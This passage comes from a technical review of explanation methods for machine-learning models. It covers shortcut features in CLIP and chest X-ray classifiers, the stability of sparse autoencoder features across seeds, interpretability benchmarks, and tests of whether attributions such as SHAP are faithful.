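BiLRP, which traces the similarity of two images to pairs of matching regions, linked text printed on one COVID-positive image to text printed on another. LRP showed that the classifier also relied on such markings. For negative images, it used markings in the upper right corner. These markings differ between the NIH images and GitHub's negative images, which may be why the classifier misclassified many of GitHub's negative images as positive.

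This is plausible, but the researchers did not report what happens when the text is removed. All the positive images came from GitHub and 94% of the negative training images came from the NIH, so any visible difference between the collections could have misled the classifier. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) shows why it matters to check the effect of removing a suspected cause. It linked part of a chest X-ray network to printed annotations, but switching that part off had no measurable effect on the results.

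Breaking down the errors by source would have revealed the false positives without any explanation method, but only if someone had known the sources and thought to compare them. BiLRP needed neither the sources nor the diagnoses.

### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

The evidence is stronger for ordinary photographs, because the researchers changed the suspicious feature. They trained linear classifiers to tell apart eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish, using representations from three unsupervised models, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. They compared these with a network trained with labels.

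BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks partly by a logo printed in the corner of both, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. The researchers then added a similar logo to all 400 test images of trucks. For the fish images, they selected photographs with people in them and reweighted the classes so that the presence of a person no longer indicated the kind of fish.

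| Model | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP, repaired | 85.2% | 85.0% | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

CLIP's drop of 4.5 points is only 18 images, but with the logo, 55% of its errors were other trucks misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models. We would expect this if CLIP's representation had led the classifier to treat the logo as a sign of a garbage truck.

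To repair CLIP, the researchers removed the five feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. A feature map records where in an image the network detects a certain pattern. Removing 10 worked about as well, but removing 20 lowered accuracy to 81.2% with or without the logo.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to larger versions of CLIP in *Dyslexify*. They searched the network's attention heads, which control which image regions it combines, for those that focused on text. Switching off at most about a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 22%, while accuracy on the same kind of images without text fell by less than 1%. Because they found these heads without LRP, the result is useful support for the earlier finding, though the two studies share an author.

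The fish results are less clear. BiLRP showed that all three unsupervised models matched photographs by the people in them instead of the fish, and that CLIP focused on faces. Yet CLIP's accuracy was only 2.7 points lower on photographs with people, compared with 2.0 points for the network trained with labels. SimCLR did no better on photographs without people (78.4%) than on those with them. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse on photographs with people, scoring 75.6% compared with 81.1% on those without. A model can therefore represent an irrelevant feature strongly without making a later classifier much less accurate.

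### Training methods and data

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults more to how the models learn than to the data. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and a word printed in an image often helps it find the right caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same photograph. If a person stands in the middle, both versions will probably show that person, so the network can solve the task without representing the fish. This would explain why CLIP relied on the logo and the other two did not.

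*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) likewise traces CLIP's ability to read to its training objective. But CLIP also learned from different data, images and captions from the internet, so comparing it with SimCLR changes both the method and the data. A better experiment would retrain CLIP on the same images with the printed text removed, and train the other methods on CLIP's images.

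The data clearly also played a part. A logo can only mislead a truck classifier if it occurs mostly with one kind of truck, and the X-ray classifier learned from two very different collections. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites research on four chest X-ray collections which found that the data was the main cause of failure, ahead of the network's design. That research compared network designs, not training tasks, so it does not refute the explanation for CLIP.

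The argument against blaming the data is strongest for D2Neighbors, because its formula gives wood grain the same weight as a scratch of equal contrast, and nothing in its training can change this. A supervised model could learn from labelled defects that the grain is irrelevant.

### How a fault spreads

A classifier built on a representation can only use what the representation contains. If the fish features are missing, training the classifier on more labelled fish won't add them. A feature that is too prominent is also a problem. Suppose printed text changes a representation by 10 units and a diseased lung changes it by 1. A linear classifier needs a weight ten times as large on the lung feature to respond to both equally, and training usually penalises large weights. So if text and disease occur together in the training images, the classifier will rely mostly on the text.

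Many developers build on the same representation, so a fault in it can spread to all their models. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the researchers' institute, calls models such as CLIP "a single point of failure" and says that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) notes that several large models that answer questions about images contain CLIP encoders. Suppressing the parts of CLIP that read text helped it recognise objects in images with misleading text, and helped the larger models answer questions about such images.

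Kauffmann and colleagues therefore prefer to repair the shared model, so that its users don't each have to find and fix the fault. However, a feature that is irrelevant to one task may be essential to another. For example, a model that ignores text is safer for sorting trucks but can't read road signs. So Hufe and colleagues recommend their altered models for uses where the risk of manipulation outweighs the benefit of reading text.

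### Can the heatmaps be trusted?

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge. The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark did not help distinguish them. The third had no watermarks. On watermarked test images, five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance for networks from all three conditions.

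The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method. The watermark's role in training, where it was either informative or evenly distributed, explained at most 3%, even though it affected what the networks learned. For networks trained with the informative watermark, AUROC fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to use it as a clue.

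Clark and colleagues tested supervised networks and did not include BiLRP. But BiLRP consists of LRP explanations, so it could have highlighted the text on the X-rays only because the text was conspicuous. This objection is weaker for the trucks, where BiLRP highlighted the logo for CLIP but not for SimCLR or Barlow Twins. If the logo stood out only because of its sharp edges, BiLRP should have highlighted it for all three. Accuracy also fell after the researchers added the logo and recovered after the repair, and neither result depends on the heatmaps being right.

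A search found no attempt to repeat the study's experiments. *Model Science* (2025) cites it as showing that unsupervised models are vulnerable to the Clever Hans effect, but does not repeat the experiments. Pedersen and colleagues looked for similar faults in MedCLIP, another medical model, without heatmaps. They trained simple classifiers on its internal layers to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. The final classifier had an AUROC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This is consistent with a reliance on drains, but the gap is small, and three of the five images they inspected showed a drain but were labelled as having none.

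Explaining a model can suggest a fault that ordinary test scores miss, but confirming the fault takes a further test, such as adding a logo to an image or changing the resizing method. The published cases all concern images, and the researchers selected them. To learn how reliable the method is, someone would have to explain a random selection of unsupervised models, record every suspected fault before testing it, and count how many turn out to matter.

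## Do language models, which are trained mostly without labels, fit the pattern?

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), which is a form of self-supervised learning. Companies usually add a shorter round of training on examples of good answers, but most of the training text has no labels. Language models still attract a great deal of explanation research, which is not what we would expect if models trained without labels lack explanation methods.

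Language models fit the pattern when their outputs and internal representations are considered separately. The output is a named token, so the methods developed for supervised models work on it. The internal representations have unnamed axes and are as hard to explain as those of other unsupervised models.

### The next word as a named output

Given the text "The capital of France is", a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A user can explain the score for "Paris" with LIME or integrated gradients, just like a classifier's score for one class. To find out why the model scored "Paris" higher than "Lyon", the user can explain the difference between the two scores.

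A longer answer can also be reduced to one number, because its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the user's text and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer. But a named output is not always the one the user cares about. Someone who wants to know why a model refused a request first has to decide which words count as a refusal.

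Each layer of a language model turns each token into a new representation, with 512 axes in the small model Pythia-70M and thousands in larger ones. A single axis often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Crabbé and van der Schaar's wrapper could show which words of the input shaped a representation, but not what it represents. To find that out, researchers look for new axes whose meanings people can name.

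### How a sparse autoencoder works

The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns without labels to break representations into simpler parts. It explains one unsupervised model by training another. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe its basic form. An encoder turns the representation $x$ of a token into a much longer vector $h$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

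$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers call the entries of $h$ features, although here the word means a pattern inside the model and not a part of the input. Each feature has a direction in the original space, given by its column of $W_D$, and together these directions form the SAE's dictionary. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

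The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of $h$, so it keeps most features at zero for any given token.

Suppose a representation has two axes and often takes the value $(2, 2)$. An SAE could rebuild it from the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each with an activation of 2, or from the single direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ with an activation of 2.83. Both reconstructions are exact, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.40 for the first and 0.28 for the second. Training therefore tends to give a common pattern its own feature, even if the dictionary then has more features than the representation has axes. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

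The features still need names. Karvonen and colleagues have a language model read texts that activate a feature and write a description, such as "adverbs of frequency". The model then gets 14 new texts, ten picked at random and four that activate the feature, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The accuracy of its predictions is the feature's interpretability score. A poor description can still score well. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a model that predicted no activation for all 14 texts would be right about ten of them, or 71%.

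### Different seeds, different features

A number called the seed determines the random weights an SAE starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

The researchers paired the features of the two SAEs twice, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's, each time maximizing the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Larger dictionaries generally overlapped less, so dictionary size may account for part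 of this difference.

Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the features in an average SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had convincing descriptions. In a comparison of two of the SAEs, one feature without a close match responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87.

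*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Among 96 SAEs trained on a layer of GPT-2, a feature of one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others on average. The two results cannot be compared directly, because this study compared only the decoder's directions, which is a looser test, and used a different model and a smaller dictionary.

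They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table shows SAE types with a similar number of active features per token. Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the representations, where 1 is perfect.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
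| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.6% or less |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The oldest type of SAE is the most stable but reconstructs the representations worst, so researchers who chose SAEs for their reconstruction would have moved towards less stable ones without noticing. Longer training improves stability only up to a point; for the TopK SAE, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

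### Artefacts or alternative dictionaries?

These results may mean that the unstable features are artefacts of the SAE that the language model does not use. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, and the names of the resulting features could still score highly. A convincing name is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real. The stable features almost disappeared in this test, which suggests that those in the trained GPT-2 reflect something it learned.

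The unstable features also had little effect. They are active less often, so the researchers switched off four of them for every stable one, but this still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off the stable features did. The names of unstable features mostly described spelling or punctuation, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

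Alternatively, several dictionaries may be equally valid. Suppose part of a representation can point in any direction on a plane, and all directions are equally common. One SAE might learn features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another learns the opposite three, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The two dictionaries reconstruct the directions equally well, but their closest features are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Under the usual threshold of 0.7, none of their features match, although both dictionaries describe the same plane.

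Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data containing 80 features that pointed in general directions and 20 that lay in the same plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features of one SAE also occupied much the same region as those of another.

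However, that region is large, with an effective dimension about 60% of the full space's, compared with 80% for stable features. A random region covering 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of a random vector's squared length, so some overlap would occur by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

Low agreement between seeds cannot settle the question alone. *PhysSAE* (2026), which examines networks that solve physics equations, interprets a mean cosine similarity of about 0.35 between matched features as a sign of "different but equally valid decompositions", but invented features would also disagree between seeds. The artificial data and the shared region are better evidence that at least some unstable features likely belong to alternative dictionaries, though the rest may still be artefacts.

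On either reading, one SAE cannot provide a complete list of what a model represents. Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that such a list could help people check that a model will never lie. But if one SAE has no feature for lying, another trained with a different seed might have one, so the missing feature would not show that the model is honest.

### Making features more stable

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, limit where features can point. In an ordinary SAE, a feature may point in a direction that no real representation comes near. An archetypal SAE builds each feature as a weighted average of real representations. Since millions of them would be too many to handle, the researchers first ran k-means and used 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version also allows a small deviation:

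$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The rows of $C$ are the fixed centres. Each row of $W$ contains one feature's weights, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. $\Lambda$ is the deviation, and the method limits its size.

On the image model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched features from different runs was 0.54 for TopK and 0.93 for the relaxed version. Both explained about 89% of the variance. In artificial pictures made of four objects each, single features from the relaxed version detected which objects were present with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK.

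Some of the stability may come from how the dictionary is initialised. The published pseudocode starts each feature at one of the centres rather than in a random direction, so runs with the same centres would begin with the same dictionary. Fel and colleagues tested only image models, so it is not yet known whether the method works as well for language.

A simpler remedy is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, did this for TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among features still working after training, the share that recurred between seeds rose from less than 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active features per token, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features working, so the number of shared features rose from fewer than 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty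 would have learned similar features, but did not test this.

They also tried steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the representations while the model writes, to move the text towards the feature's concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but the higher figure excludes 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE because they had no valid description. Counting them as failures lowers the rate to 8%.

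Researchers can also combine features from SAEs trained with different seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues removed near-duplicates, kept the features that recurred most often and briefly retrained the resulting SAE, which reconstructed the representations almost as well as an ordinary one. This method requires several training runs, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns about the extra computation. The review also recommends reporting stability between seeds alongside reconstruction error, which would at least show how much the features vary.

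### Benchmarks and simpler methods

Good reconstruction does not guarantee good explanations, which makes SAEs harder to compare. Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. One is how well the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original representation. Another is whether changing some features alters one fact and leaves others alone. For example, after the change, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

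The Matryoshka SAE, which learns general and specific features in nested groups, was best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity, but it rebuilt the representations less accurately than TopK. The pressure to use few features can also distort the features. If one feature means "starts with S" and another responds to a particular word that starts with S, the SAE can use one fewer feature by not activating the first for that word. The general feature then has unexplained gaps, a fault called feature absorption.

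SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with each other, although Karvonen and colleagues note that simple baselines do better on several tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with many other methods on two versions of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each layer. The two tasks are detecting a concept in a text and steering the model towards it. Another language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

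| Method | Labelled examples | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen by its name | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | Yes | – | 0.615 |

Difference in means takes the average representation of texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. It beat the SAE on both tasks, but prompting the model was by far the best way to steer it.

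The comparison is partly unfair to SAEs, which had learned their features without labels. When the researchers used the labelled examples to choose a feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries therefore often contained a suitable feature, but the automatic names led the researchers to the wrong one. Word counts also scored highly without using any information from inside the model, so most concepts in the artificial texts must have been recognisable from their vocabulary.

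Better labels did not help with steering in this test. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later brought SAEs close to LoRA's performance on AxBench by using supervision to select and name features. This partly restores the case for SAE features, but it relies on the labels that SAEs were supposed to do without.

*MIB*, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), has separate tracks for finding the parts of a model that matter for a task and for finding concepts in its representations. Attribution methods were among the best at finding the important parts. They can start from the model's answer, so they benefit from a named output. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, was best at finding concepts, and SAE features did no better than the original neurons.

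This seems to contradict Karvonen and colleagues' finding that single SAE features predicted concepts much better than single axes of the representation, but the tests differ. A feature can predict a concept well even if the model does not use that feature. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that in MIB, researchers change the supposed concept and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Later entries to the benchmark got better results on the concept track with non-linear methods, so the first ranking was not final.

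All three benchmarks rely heavily on concepts specified in advance. Many SAEBench tests need concepts with reliable labels, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such concepts cover only a small part of what a language model represents. An SAE might therefore be good at finding unexpected concepts without scoring higher for it.

These results also help explain the gap between supervised and unsupervised models. Methods with access to labels or a named output still tend to do better, despite the effort spent on language models, which suggests that a lack of interest is not the only cause of the gap.

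### The price of a dictionary

Karvonen and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens, and Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reconstruction quality of those trained on 500 million, and that training on 25 million usually removed most of the remaining difference.

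The features themselves needed more data. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features from the 5-million-token run had a close match in the full run, compared with 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights, so SAEs with different seeds would probably agree even less.

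The saving is also smaller than the token counts suggest, because the researchers ran the language model on the full stream of text and then discarded up to 99% of the representations. This shows how few representations an SAE needs, but saving computing time would require running the language model on less text.

Naming features takes additional computing time. Karvonen and colleagues report that describing and scoring 1,000 features takes nine minutes per SAE. At that rate, the 131,000 features of the Llama SAE would take about 20 hours. The full set of eight tests takes 110 minutes per SAE on one graphics card, after about two and a half hours of preparation that later tests can reuse.

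Labelled examples are much cheaper when the concept is known. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each artificial text, so the 144 training texts for one concept cost less than a cent. But the user has to know which concept to look for, while SAEs can find concepts that nobody thought to label. For example, Fel and colleagues found a feature in DINOv2 that responds to barbers but not to their customers.

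## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it describes what the model does. It can have either quality without the other. The features that sparse autoencoders found in a GPT-2 with random weights often got convincing names, although the model had learned nothing. An explanation that a model uses the word "Posting" to decide whether a text is about atheism sounds absurd, but it may be faithful.

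### What people find convincing

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey of 148 people that measured plausibility. Respondents saw photographs of well-known animals with explanations of an image classifier's predictions. They could choose up to two explanations as the best, and did not know which method had produced each one. ProtoPNet, which uses learned prototypes, received 1,045 points, the concept-based method ACE 763, and RISE 643.

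The respondents also said which parts of each animal matter most for recognising it. For some animals, their answers correlated strongly with their choice of explanation. People who expected stripes to matter for tigers and zebras tended to prefer ProtoPNet, and those who expected the trunk to matter for elephants tended to prefer ACE. This suggests that people like explanations that match how they themselves recognise animals. If a classifier recognised zebras by the grass behind them, a faithful explanation would highlight the grass, and few people would probably choose it.

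In a pilot study, the different graphical styles of the three methods confused people, so the final survey used one style for all of them. A survey like this can show whether people understand and accept an explanation, but finding out whether it is faithful requires testing it against the model.

### Deleting and inserting features

Deletion tests remove features in the order of their attributions, and insertion tests start from the baseline and restore them in the same order. If the output changes quickly at first, the explanation has probably ranked the important features highest.

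Both tests can mislead when features can stand in for each other. Take $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the larger of its two inputs, at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero:

| Features at their real value | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 |

Deleting either feature alone changes nothing, which suggests that neither matters, but inserting either one into the baseline raises the output from 0 to 1, which suggests that each accounts for the whole increase. The Shapley value of each feature is 0.5, the average of these two effects.

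Deleting the features one after the other cannot distinguish an explanation that gives each feature 0.5 from one that gives all the credit to $x_1$, because the output goes from 1 to 1 to 0 in both cases.

Deleting both features at once does show that they matter together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes giving attributions to groups of features, and proves that attributions to single features can fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features. In this example, the pair would get an attribution of 1, which is how far the output falls when both are deleted. But a model with many features has too many possible groups to test them all.

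The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the deleted features. A black square over a dog's ear creates an image unlike those in the training data, and the classifier's score may fall because of the square's edges rather than the missing ear. The choice of replacement can also favour methods that use the same replacement as their reference point, as in the test of neuralization on handwritten digits.

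### Retraining and random weights

Remove and retrain (ROAR) avoids unfamiliar inputs by deleting the top-ranked features from the training and test data, then training a new model. If the new model is much less accurate, the features were important.

However, the retrained model may work differently from the original. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always identical and the original model uses only $x_1$. An explanation that credits only $x_1$ is then correct. But when ROAR deletes $x_1$, the retrained model learns to use $x_2$ and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation fails the test. ROAR measures whether the deleted features contain information that the remaining features lack, not which features the original model used.

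Another test changes the model and checks whether the explanation changes with it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. For some popular methods, the maps barely changed, so although they looked convincing, they could not have revealed much about what the networks had learned.

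Passing this test proves little, since a method that returned random noise would pass. A method can also fail it while giving correct attributions. For $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ at $(10, 0.1)$ with a baseline of zero, the attributions are 20 and 0.3. If random weights of −1 and 4 replace the original ones, the attributions become −10 and 0.4. All four numbers are exactly right, but a map that shows only their sizes would look much the same in both cases, because the input is the same and $x_1$ is much larger than $x_2$.

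### Models with known reasons

Researchers can also create data with a known rule, train a model on them and check whether the explanation finds the rule. Stefanowski cites an experiment of this kind by Guidotti. Some explanation methods that produce rules missed some relevant features as the number of features grew, and some attribution methods missed relevant features or weighted them wrongly. This happened even though surrogate models can score well on fidelity, which is how closely their predictions match the original model's.

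But a model may not have learned the rule its designers intended, as with the network that counted matching digits. The test would then count a faithful explanation as an error. Building the model by hand removes this uncertainty, as in the test of the autoencoder with a built-in sum rule.

Even a known formula does not settle how to divide the credit between features. For example, people who understand how $\max(x_1, x_2)$ works may still disagree about whether each feature deserves 0.5 at $(1,1)$. Tests with known models are best at exposing clear mistakes, such as credit for a feature that the model never uses.

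### What an attribution reveals about nearby inputs

Many people use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such predictions can be no better than guessing. Its main theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model.

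A model with a single feature shows why the theorem holds. Completeness then fixes the attribution as the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| B: $3x$ up to 0.5, then $2 - x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C: $-x$ up to 0.5, then $x - 1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

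A and B have the same attribution, but a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. C has an attribution of zero, yet its output changes as fast as A's. All three attributions correctly measure the difference from the baseline, but they don't measure how the model behaves near the input.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, as an all-black image usually does. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to combine any local behaviour under study with straight pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, there is a model that has both. A user who sees only the attribution therefore cannot be sure of doing better than a coin toss at telling whether the output will rise or fall.

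This is a worst-case result, so it might not hold for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it was unusually sensitive to the feature. In almost all cases, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results about as well as guessing. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on the images no method did much better than guessing.

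The result matters because people draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' survival results. Model C shows that a near-zero Shapley value does not imply the absence of an effect.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a broader conclusion about when explanations are informative, meaning that they narrow down which functions the model could plausibly be computing. Gradients and counterfactuals are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is not informative if the model could be any decision tree. This is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, because a gradient gives the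 function's slope at one point and leaves open how the function continues. Explanations become informative only with further assumptions about the model, which Günther and colleagues work out for several methods.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model many times to find out. In their example, ten pixels contain a watermark, and the user wants to know whether changing them by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such a sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this works only for narrow questions.

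Users can also act on an explanation and see whether the model improves. Stefanowski describes DetoxAI, a system for finding and removing bias in image networks. Heatmaps suggested that networks trained on photographs of faces used neckties, which are strongly linked to gender in these data. The networks also consistently misclassified people with neckties as not smiling. After the researchers applied methods for making a network "unlearn" a concept, most of the networks relied less on neckties and treated the groups more equally. However, one method they tested adjusts only the decision threshold. That can make the results fairer without changing which parts of an image the network uses, so fairer results alone do not confirm the heatmaps.

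### Do Shapley values reward irrelevant features?

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead. They consider sets of features whose values, when fixed, guarantee the model's output whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set that contains no unnecessary features, and irrelevant otherwise.

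Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two features that can each be 0 or 1. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 regardless of $x_2$. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is −0.5 when $x_2 = 0$ and 1.5 when $x_2 = 1$. For the input $(1,1)$, only $x_1$ is relevant, because it guarantees the output by itself. SHAP compares the output with the average over all four possible inputs:

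| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 1.25 |
| both | 1 |

Adding $x_1$ first raises the average by 0.25, and adding it second lowers the average by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding the irrelevant feature $x_2$ first raises the average by 0.5, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

One reply is that these numbers address a different question, which is how the output came to be 0.25 above average. For someone who does not know $x_1$, learning that $x_2 = 1$ does raise the expected output. *Null importance* (2026) supports this view by pointing out that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the function $v$ that assigns a value to each set of features. Here, a zero for $x_1$ means that its effects cancel out on average, not that it has no effect.

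This justifies the mathematics, but not the common reading of Shapley values as a ranking of importance. $x_1$ did influence this output, even though its value is zero. However, Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading whenever a relevant feature gets zero or an irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. By that definition, an average that includes other possible inputs will often be misleading.

How often SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one depends on how one counts. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of these functions, the problem occurs for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. It occurs in only about 10% of all combinations of function and input, and an irrelevant feature ranks first in about 0.2% of combinations. Real models are not a random sample of such functions, so these figures don't show how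 often SHAP misleads in practice.

Changing the baseline does not reliably solve the problem. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports early experiments suggesting that fixed baselines make it worse. In the example above, the baseline $(0,0)$ gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, so the irrelevant feature, $x_2$, still ranks first. The baseline $(0,1)$ gives −0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

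The critics have since softened their position. In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanations "fundamentally flawed", but *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem only to the choice of $v$. It proposes setting $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise. In the example, $x_1$ then gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ with binary features, each feature still gets 0.5.

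The new scores are consistent with relevance by design, but they don't show how far the output would move or in which direction. Verifying that a set of features guarantees the output of a complex model is also hard, so the researchers' tool, nuSHAP, can instead check this on a sample of inputs, though a set that passes may fail on an input outside the sample.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings produced by SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven data sets, measuring their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0 on handwritten digits but 0.84 on the iris flower data, so their finding of "essentially no correlation" does not hold for every data set. A low overlap also does not show which tool is more faithful, because the two define importance differently.

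### True to the model, misleading about the world

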